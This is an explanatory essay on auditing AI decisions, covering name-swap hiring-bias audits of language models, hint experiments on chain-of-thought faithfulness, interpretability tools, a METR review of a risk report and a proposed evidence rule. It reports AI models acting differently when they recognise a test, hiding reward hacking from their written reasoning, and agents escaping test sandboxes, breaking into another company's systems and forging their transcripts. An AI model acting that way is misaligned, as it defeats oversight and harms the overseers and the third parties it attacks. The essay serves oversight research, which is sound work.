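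Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap in that experiment at 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues give 1.6, the figure after adjusting for employer and occupation.

In a matched-application experiment, an employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would notice, so researchers can send each employer only a few applications and have to average over many employers. They learn that employers as a group prefer applicants named Emily to those named Lakisha, but not whether a particular Lakisha would have got a call if her name had been Emily.

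A language model has no access to earlier requests unless someone includes them in the new one. Researchers can therefore show it the same résumé thousands of times, changing only the name, and compare its assessments. They can also repeat the experiment on the next version of the model, and none of this wastes recruiters' time.

### What the model audits found

Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. The two candidates in a pair differed only in whether their names were typical of Black or White Americans. The model had to answer yes or no when asked whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

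GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443. The gap in favour of White names was therefore 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total. Every later model had either no clear gap or one in favour of Black names, up to 3.01 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap by race or sex.

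Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how developers train models to behave reversed the bias. This is plausible, but the study included only one model from before 2024, GPT-3.5, which is not enough to show what other models of its generation were like.

The average gap also doesn't show how often the two verdicts in a pair differed. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two candidates different verdicts in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, but most of these differences went in opposite directions and cancelled out. Some may have been random, since tests of model graders showed that a model can contradict itself even with its randomness set to zero. Others may have depended on particular names. Sending each application twice under the same name would show how much of the 15% was noise.

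Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, lists eight earlier audits with conflicting results. Two found that models favoured women or minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. In one of the mixed studies, which covered about 361,000 résumés, models gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, call these effects mild, at 1% to 2%. In the other mixed study, GPT-3.5 and a Llama model preferred candidates with women's names when choosing among several, but suggested lower salaries for them when judging one at a time.

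Keita and colleagues also found that models estimated lower salaries for women. They turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into 12 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, mostly older ones, estimated a salary for every version, and the estimates for male versions averaged between 0.98% and 2.82% higher.

But the male and female versions also differed in their adjectives. The researchers had used words like "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, to imitate the way people often describe them. They used 300 résumés to separate the effect of the adjectives from that of the name, title and pronouns. Three of four models gave a higher estimate for a male name, title and pronouns when acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one of four did when acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was clear, it explained between a third and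 three-fifths of the gap, and the adjectives explained the rest.

A name can also signal more than race. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), two models judged people with Hispanic names to be born abroad in 70% and 100% of ratings, but people with Black or White names in no more than 10%. A penalty for Hispanic names could therefore be a penalty for being an immigrant. Other signals of race may give different results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which the size and even the direction of a bias depended on how the prompt indicated a person's group.

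### Simple and realistic prompts

Audits of models are easy to run partly because the prompts are short. A real screening prompt might also include a description of the company and instructions on how selective to be. Karvonen and Marks tested whether such details matter, using 111 real résumés from people in information technology. All their prompts included an instruction not to discriminate.

With a simple prompt, the four open models in the study recommended interviews at rates that differed by race by less than about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

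These three models showed no measurable gap when they had to reason in writing before answering, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under that instruction, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced it.) An auditor who tested only the first prompt would have called the models fair and missed the gap that an employer could produce by adding one sentence.

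Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates and women. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but the bias was about as large after they removed the statements. They don't explain why context has this effect. The models are also no longer new, so the sizes of the gaps may differ in current ones.

Removing names from résumés would not have eliminated the bias. In another experiment, the researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. The open models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

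Changing the models' internal activity worked better than giving them instructions. The researchers measured how a model's internal activity differed between texts about Black and White people, and between texts about men and women. While the model read a résumé, they shifted its activity to the midpoint between the two groups. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in all their tests, and usually below 1, even when the only clue to an applicant's group was a college. Scores on general exam questions fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer who rents a closed model through the internet could not make this change, but the model's developer could.

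### Ratings, rankings and list order

Lukk suspected that earlier audits disagreed because they used different kinds of verdict. To test this, Lukk had 14 models judge invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants, and gave Hispanic and Asian claimants a small advantage too. When they ranked several appeals together, they put Asian claimants 0.067 places lower than White claimants. The effects were tiny, but a researcher using only one format would have reported bias in only one direction.

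Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They planned 36 comparisons between White applicants and other groups. About two would look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of comparisons. After the correction, none of the 36 differences was significant.

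A result like this is informative only if the test could have found a bias. The researchers altered some rankings to create gaps of known size and checked whether their analysis detected them. The analysis measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but could not distinguish the 0.08 from zero. In hiring, a much larger sample let them rule out a ranking penalty as big as Lukk's, but they could not rule one out in lending or medicine.

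The order of the list mattered at least as much as race. The first applicant on a list ranked 0.11 places higher than otherwise expected. This is roughly twice the largest difference between groups, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the two effects could be equal. An employer could largely remove this advantage by shuffling the list and averaging several rankings, which would be much harder with a human recruiter.

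Vohra and Ravikiran also caught a mistake in their own study. In one part, the Black and White names were attached to different applications, which made new wording seem to lower the scores of Black applicants by 0.32 points. The difference fell to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications. Software that generates thousands of files can easily make this kind of error, and reading a few of the files is unlikely to reveal it.

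### When the model recognises the test

A covert audit works only if its subjects don't know about it. The employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study thought they were reading real applications. If they had known about the study, they could have called back applicants named Emily and Lakisha at equal rates until it ended, and the researchers would have found no discrimination even if the employers normally discriminated.

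A prompt that resembles a bias test could get a more careful answer than an ordinary request, even though a model has no reputation to protect. The model's training data may contain many published bias tests along with discussions of the right answers, and developers also train models to avoid discriminating in obvious cases.

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested whether making a prompt look more like a test changes which pronouns six open models use. For example, a model read that there was a person with a moustache, and the researchers measured which pronoun it was most likely to use next. Other versions gave an instruction, as a test would, or mentioned gender. For most models, the changes moved about half of the probability from one pronoun to another, generally away from "he" and towards "they". However, asking for a "gendered pronoun" also changes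 the question, so the shift does not prove that the models had recognised a test.

Lukk found a similar pattern when models divided $10,000 among several people. When the appeals were identical except for names that signalled race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the appeals also told different stories, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests the models may have recognised the first version as a test, but acknowledges that equal shares are also the right answer for identical appeals. The larger gap is also weak evidence of hidden bias, because it was measured regardless of which group received more, so random differences in how models treated the stories would have increased it.

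In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, models ranked otherwise identical applications as equal every time, both when the names differed by race and when the applications differed only in a hobby or a similar neighbourhood. Equal rankings are therefore not evidence that a model is concealing a racial preference. But when asked what the request was for, the models called both kinds of comparison a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, so the study could not show whether they were responding to the identical text or to the apparent test.

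Asking a model whether it recognised a test is also unreliable. Vohra and Ravikiran disguised some of their tests by giving the applicants different qualifications. When the models chose from a list of possible purposes, they called 70% of the disguised tests fairness tests, but they said the same of 74% of applicant lists with no difference in race or sex. When the models had to answer in their own words, they called 2% of the disguised tests fairness tests, so the list of purposes had evidently suggested the answer.

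Models also often recognize tests outside bias research. The think tank IAPS reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, up from 72% for the model before it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's figures for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, signs inside the model suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced one of its choices. The audit was part of an alignment assessment, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, and did not test hiring.

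Such figures don't show how much a model's behaviour changes as a result, or in which direction, and cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about this. Another post on the forum, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), reports a small experiment on a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and it concerns cheating rather than discrimination, but an audit could similarly understate a hiring model's bias if the model recognises the test.

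Employers are in the best position to run a covert audit. A company could submit matched applications to its own screening system on different days, mixed in with real ones and using its usual prompt and job descriptions, so that each test request would look like any other. It could repeat the audit whenever its supplier changed the model. It would have to remove the invented candidates before a recruiter phoned them.

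Outsiders have far less access. Most of the largest American companies use Workday's screening software, and in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Testing the model alone with a short prompt could not settle these claims, because it would leave out the rest of the software and each employer's settings. Without the company's cooperation, a researcher would have to answer real job advertisements with invented résumés and wait for the replies, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did.

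## Asking a model to give its reasons

Matched applications can show that an employer prefers some groups, but they don't explain any single rejection. A rejected applicant who wants to know why usually has to ask, and in many settings the law or a professional code requires the decision-maker to answer in writing.

Written reasons let a reviewer find a wrong fact. If a benefits officer writes that a disability claim was refused because the claimant drives to work, but the claimant sold the car two years ago, an appeal panel can correct the mistake. In the virtual-reality study, the examiner penalised a student for a lumbar puncture that never happened, and this error could be corrected only because the examiner had given the reason aloud. Reasons can also show that the officer ignored something, as when a refusal letter discusses the claimant's knee at length but never mentions the claimant's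 epilepsy.

Improper motives are harder to find, because people rarely write them down. In 1987, prosecutors in Georgia rejected every Black candidate for the jury that tried Timothy Foster for murder. They said one woman, at 34, was too young, but they had not objected to eight white candidates under 36. Foster's lawyers later obtained the prosecutors' notes, in which someone had highlighted the names of the Black candidates in green. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2016.

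If the only stated ground for a refusal is false, the refusal has no support, so the benefits panel doesn't need to know what the officer was thinking. In Foster's case, the court had to determine what had really motivated the prosecutors, and their stated reasons were useful mainly because the court could compare them with how the prosecutors had treated other people.

### How well people explain their own choices

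Even honest people can be wrong about why they did something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the one on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone asked about it denied that it had mattered.

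In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they did not notice, they explained a choice they had not made, and some praised features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

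The same thing can happen in hiring decisions, which carry more weight. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen had people assess a man and a woman for jobs such as police chief. The assessors changed their view of what the job required to match the strengths of the candidate of the preferred sex, rather than rating the two candidates' strengths differently. A reviewer who read their reasons would have found a sensible account of the job in every file. The discrimination disappeared when assessors had to commit to criteria before they learned the candidates' sex.

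Choosing between stockings or faces is quick and trivial, so these results don't show that a judge's twenty-page ruling misstates the judge's reasons. Someone who has to write out an argument before deciding may change their mind when the argument fails. But the studies weaken the complaint that machines are uniquely unable to explain their decisions, and some philosophers have concluded that explanations are the wrong thing to ask for.

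### Whether a good record is enough

The ethicist Alex London made this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies moods. They were right to prescribe both, because patients got better. London also argues that medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so preferring treatments and programs that people can explain may lead to more deaths.

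Doctors in the 1980s relied on such a theory when they gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, which are a sign of danger after an attack. The explanation was clear, and the drugs did suppress the beats. But when researchers tested two of the drugs against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, give the general version of the argument, which they developed for computer simulations. They argue that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives correct results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that a process is reliable without anyone following it step by step: formal checks of the program and comparisons with measurements, tests of whether the result survives changes in the assumptions, the history of the method's successes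 and failures, and expert judgement. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, compare this to how people come to trust instruments such as microscopes without understanding how they work.

On the opposing view, all of this holds for cases like those already tested, but users can't tell from the record which new cases are like them. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes shortcuts, in which a system predicts well by using features that have little to do with what it is supposed to detect. A network might sort scans into cancer and non-cancer by using non-medical information that someone left in the image. Its record would be excellent until it was used on images without that information. Users who didn't know about the shortcut could not set sensible limits on where to use the network, which is the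 problem Wood and Rebera raised with their example of the security guard.

How much this matters depends on what people do with the output. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) describes a case from mathematics in which it hardly mattered. Researchers suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property from the geometric ones, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then identified the three geometric quantities the predictions depended on most and used them to formulate a conjecture. The conjecture had to be justified mathematically, so nobody had to trust the network. Duede holds that opacity becomes a problem when the output is itself the claim that needs justifying, as with a diagnosis, an essay score or the rejection of a job application.

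### Two cases outside the tested range

Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American institutions. On new images from those institutions, it scored a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it 93% of the time. At a third institution, it did so 82% of the time. Networks of this kind could identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. Knowing the hospital would help predict pneumonia, because the disease appeared in about 34% of the images from one of the two original institutions and about 1% of those from the other.

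On London's view, the first figure was never a reason to use the network at the third hospital, and a new test was the way to find out whether it would work there. The test did provide the answer, but it required X-rays with known diagnoses, and somebody had to recognize that the third hospital was a new situation. A different hospital is easy to notice, but a new scanner or a change in which patients go to which X-ray room may not be, and the record would not reveal either change.

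Someone who knew that the network was using signs of the hospital could have predicted trouble wherever those signs differed, before any patient was misdiagnosed. This is the best argument for wanting to know the mechanism, but it requires knowing the right part of the mechanism, which can be hard, as aspirin shows. By 1980 doctors had used the drug for eighty years and had known for nearly a decade how it relieves pain. They had not learned from either that children who took it for flu or chickenpox were at risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness of the brain and liver. Researchers discovered the link by comparing what children with the syndrome had taken with what other children had taken for similar infections.

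The critics are right that a record doesn't show its own limits, but an explanation of one part of the system may not show them either. In both cases the discovery came from checking outcomes. Doboszewski and Elder reach a similar position from astronomy. They would let opaque programs help turn radio signals into pictures of black holes only where other methods provide an independent check, and where such a check exists they see little need for explanations. This condition takes some care to meet. They find that the more serious problem in their field is that some proposed machine-learning methods use simulations that are themselves poorly understood for the black hole at the centre of our galaxy.

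A radiologist can check a reading against a biopsy, but an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Similarly, a developer may not know whether an AI agent finished a task properly or only made it look finished. Reviewers in these last two situations rely on the reasons given for a decision, and language models readily provide them.

### Faithful reasoning and hint experiments

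Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. The steps look like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call them faithful if they reflect what produced the answer. Well-written steps may convince a reader even when they are not faithful.

The usual test for faithfulness resembles the stockings experiment but is easier to run on a model than on a shopper. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B. They ask it again with a cue added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the cue probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model's written steps mention the professor. If the steps contain only an argument for C on the merits, they are unfaithful.

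Some answers would have changed without the cue, so the count needs a correction. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, first without a cue and then with one that points to an option it had not chosen. It switches to the cued option on 200 questions and to one of the two remaining options on 60. The cue doesn't explain those 60 switches, which average 30 per option, so about 30 of the 200 were probably chance as well. That leaves about 170 switches due to the cue. If the steps mention the cue in 51 cases, the rate of faithful reasoning is 51/170, or 30%.

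Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude. One of their cues was to give the model worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. One question was whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the cue, the model's step-by-step reasoning was that such shots are part of football. When the cue pointed to "implausible", its reasoning was that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf. Cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue, one mentioned the cue.

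Those models did not have extensive training in written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on two models that did, using six kinds of cue. When the models used a cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. One cue presented the answer as information obtained through unauthorised access to a system, which an auditor would particularly want to know about. Claude mentioned that cue 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

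The same researchers also trained a model on tasks where following a planted cue to a wrong answer earned a reward. It learned to follow the cue more than 99% of the time, and in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### Cues that need no working out

The model can follow a remark about a professor and pick option C without any intermediate steps, so there may be nothing to write down. Auditors usually worry more about complicated misconduct that takes planning, such as inserting a fault into a program without anyone noticing.

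Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, tested harder tasks that the models could not complete without writing out steps. The models had great difficulty hiding what they were doing from a second model that read those steps, unless the researchers gave them substantial help. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found much the same in 2025 with cues that took several steps to decode. Given these results, chains of thought are considerably more useful than one would conclude from the 25% figure alone.

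Hint experiments may also exaggerate how often unfaithful reasoning occurs in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) planted no cues. They asked models paired questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether it is shorter, and counted how often a model gave the same answer to both and justified each one. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned in writing, although the same Claude model left out most cues in the hint experiment. The two tests measure different failures, so a low rate of contradiction doesn't show that a model would mention a professor's opinion that influenced its answer.

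The more reassuring results depend on models needing to write things down, and by late 2026 they needed to do so less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some models can also control what they write. According to Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could do this better than any model current in October 2026, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet.

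### Google's training run

Developers can make the problem worse by accident. Models in training often find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes, which is known as reward hacking. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google penalised shortcuts, but the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model could therefore lower the penalty by not mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, even if it kept taking them.

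The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes. Over the course of training, words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

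Someone who had counted the words would have reported a great improvement. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26% as the signs of them, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most shortcuts were still mentioned, so the 61% drop must partly reflect reasoning that used fewer or different words for them.

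The change affects how much an auditor can conclude from a clean transcript, meaning one that mentions no shortcut. Suppose the model took shortcuts in 10% of tasks at the start and 12.6% at the end, and never mentioned one it hadn't taken. Given a clean transcript, the chance that the model had taken a shortcut would then rise from 1.2% (0.0112 / 0.9112) at the start to 5% at the end. If a model mentioned only a quarter of its shortcuts, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned cues, a clean transcript would lower the auditor's estimate of that chance only from 10% to 7.7%.

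A mention of a shortcut is still good evidence that the model took one. A model's stated reasons can therefore show that it took a shortcut more reliably than they can show that it didn't, provided nobody has trained it to leave shortcuts out of them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Researchers at OpenAI had seen the same effect in March 2025, when a model trained to avoid writing about cheating went on cheating. Similarly, if a firm disciplines managers for writing "too old" in their interview notes, they will stop writing it but may still make the same appointments. The notes in Foster's case were revealing because the prosecutors presumably hadn't expected a court to read them.

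### Transcripts after a break-in

An investigation in 2026 relied heavily on written reasoning. In July, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), outside investigators from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

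The agents had researched how to forge, edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found successful forgeries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small, but METR could not rule out better forgeries it had missed, so 7% is a minimum.

The transcripts were still valuable, because without them the investigators would have had little idea of what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI also concluded that its system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running at the time. This is the company's estimate of its own tool's performance, but it is plausible because the agents wrote openly about forging transcripts.

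Henry searched METR's 91 pages for words such as "activation" and "interpretability" and found none. Henry suggests that the investigators should have been able to examine what the model was computing, but METR could hardly have done so because it was unable to run the model.

### Reading a model's internal activity

As a network processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Someone who could read them would not have to rely on the model's own account, much as Foster's lawyers, once they had the highlighted notes, did not have to rely on the prosecutors' account. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain networks completely by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because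 a complete explanation has proved difficult. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that translates activations into ordinary language. It starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

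The method let researchers learn things they could not have learned by reading the model's output. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so, and the researchers confirmed these cases by other means. In a separate exercise, automated auditors had to identify what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. Auditors with access to the descriptions did better than those without, sometimes even when they could not see the training data.

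The training does not directly reward a true description. Suppose an activation reflects a question from a nurse, and the description says that the user is a nurse and that the model suspects a trick. If the first half is enough to reconstruct the activation closely, the training penalizes a false second half very little. A language model also writes the descriptions, and language models are good at writing things that sound right. An auditor who reads a description has a second set of reasons, in addition to those the model gave, and needs to test it in much the same way. The obvious test is an experiment in which researchers know the cause of the behaviour because they planted it.

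Training a probe to recognise one kind of activity takes fewer resources. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect the hacking as it happens. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be welcome. Probes also detect only the kinds of activity they were trained to recognise.

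Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text to build monitors for its working systems. Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. If developers trained models against the monitors, the monitors might lose some of their value, as written reasoning did in Google's run, though an activation may be harder to disguise than a sentence.

### METR's review of a risk report

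Most outsiders can't examine a company's models, so they rely on what the company writes about them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing, among other things, that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what their developer intends. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to remove passages from their review or stop its publication, but did neither, and METR says that none of its conclusions changed.

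The section they reviewed, from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), makes its case in a series of claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic's evidence for that claim includes experience with earlier models, a review of how the current ones were trained, and an alignment assessment. The rest of the case relies partly on monitoring to catch problems.

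Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on safeguards or on the training meant to make the models behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

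A person who read only the published reasons would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably, as a tribunal might if it saw a refusal letter but not the file. The reviewers saw more of the evidence, but they worked only from the report, so they could not run their own tests on the models or search for examples beyond those Anthropic chose to include. They could check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence described, but they had much less information for judging whether that evidence was complete.

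Their agreement is also limited to the range tested in the models of July 2026, and may not hold for a more capable model. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that abilities change suddenly as models grow, and that models recognise tests more often than it thinks. Mythos 5.2, which is better at solving problems without written steps, came out in November.

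METR had much better access for another review that month, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so better access may not explain why the second could be more specific.

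## Courtroom rules for experts and witnesses applied to machine evidence

A lawyer in an American court has more power to test the other side's witnesses than METR's reviewers had to test Anthropic's evidence. The lawyer can usually demand documents before the trial, question the witness in front of the jury and call an opposing expert.

### How American courts test a witness

Witnesses swear to tell the truth and can go to prison for lying. The other side's lawyer then cross-examines them. Suppose a witness says that a red car left the car park at midnight. The witness may not have seen the car clearly, or may have forgotten, chosen a misleading word or lied. Questions about the street lighting, the months that have passed, what counts as "red" and any friendship with the accused can expose these faults.

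The hearsay rule stops people from avoiding these questions. A witness generally cannot repeat what someone said outside court as proof that it was true, because the jury would be relying on a person nobody had cross-examined. The rule has many exceptions, including one for routine business records.

Experts face a further test, because jurors can't easily tell reliable expert testimony from testimony that only sounds plausible. Before the jury hears an expert, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the judge to find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested what judges might consider, including whether anyone has tested the method and how often it goes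 wrong.

### A machine's conclusion without an expert

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. No evidence rule squarely prevents this testimony, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The hearsay rule would normally stop the officer from repeating a neighbour's opinion, but it covers only statements by people. An expert who relied on ChatGPT would have to show that it was reliable, but the officer is not testifying as an expert.

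Face recognition is a more likely source of such evidence. An operator uploads a picture from a security camera, and the software lists the most similar faces in a database. The operator can tell the jury what appeared on the screen but may not know how often the software picks the wrong person. The May 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) describes a lawsuit over a match made by police officers with no training in the software. The database consisted largely of people of colour who had received traffic tickets. The court has ruled only that the claim over the lack of training can proceed.

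An accurate error rate can mislead a jury if nobody explains it. Suppose face recognition software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different faces. A search of ten million faces would produce about ten false matches, and if the culprit is not in the database, every match is false. A jury that heard only "one in a million" would probably take a match as proof that the defendant is the culprit.

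Other rules provide some protection. Rule 901 covers authenticity, and a party can satisfy it by showing that a process produces an accurate result. But the judge needs only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably reach that conclusion, a lower standard than the one for experts. In some cases a written certificate can authenticate a computer's output without a witness.

### Proposed Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers who draft changes to the federal rules, began studying AI in 2023. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, writes in a report to its parent committee that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, but "an AI process cannot be cross-examined" (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The committee therefore borrowed from the rules for experts.

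Draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707, published for comment in August 2025, would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements for expert testimony. The draft would exempt "simple scientific instruments".

According to the agenda book, there were more than 70 written comments. According to the committee's minutes, 59 arrived by the deadline of 16 February 2026, of which 3 supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Critics said that "machine-generated" could cover emails and faxes, and that nobody could tell which instruments were simple. Some feared that the rule would let parties use AI evidence without an expert.

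On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward. It considered three redrafts, which differed mainly in when a party would need an expert. One always required an expert to persuade the judge that the system was reliable. Another also required an expert at trial. The members preferred the third, under which a party ordinarily needs an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but the judge can accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The draft explanatory note gives convincing validation tests as an example.

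The redraft replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence" and defines that term in words taken from a 2020 statute. It also drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires reasonable notice to the other side. It does not cover facts that courts already accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps.

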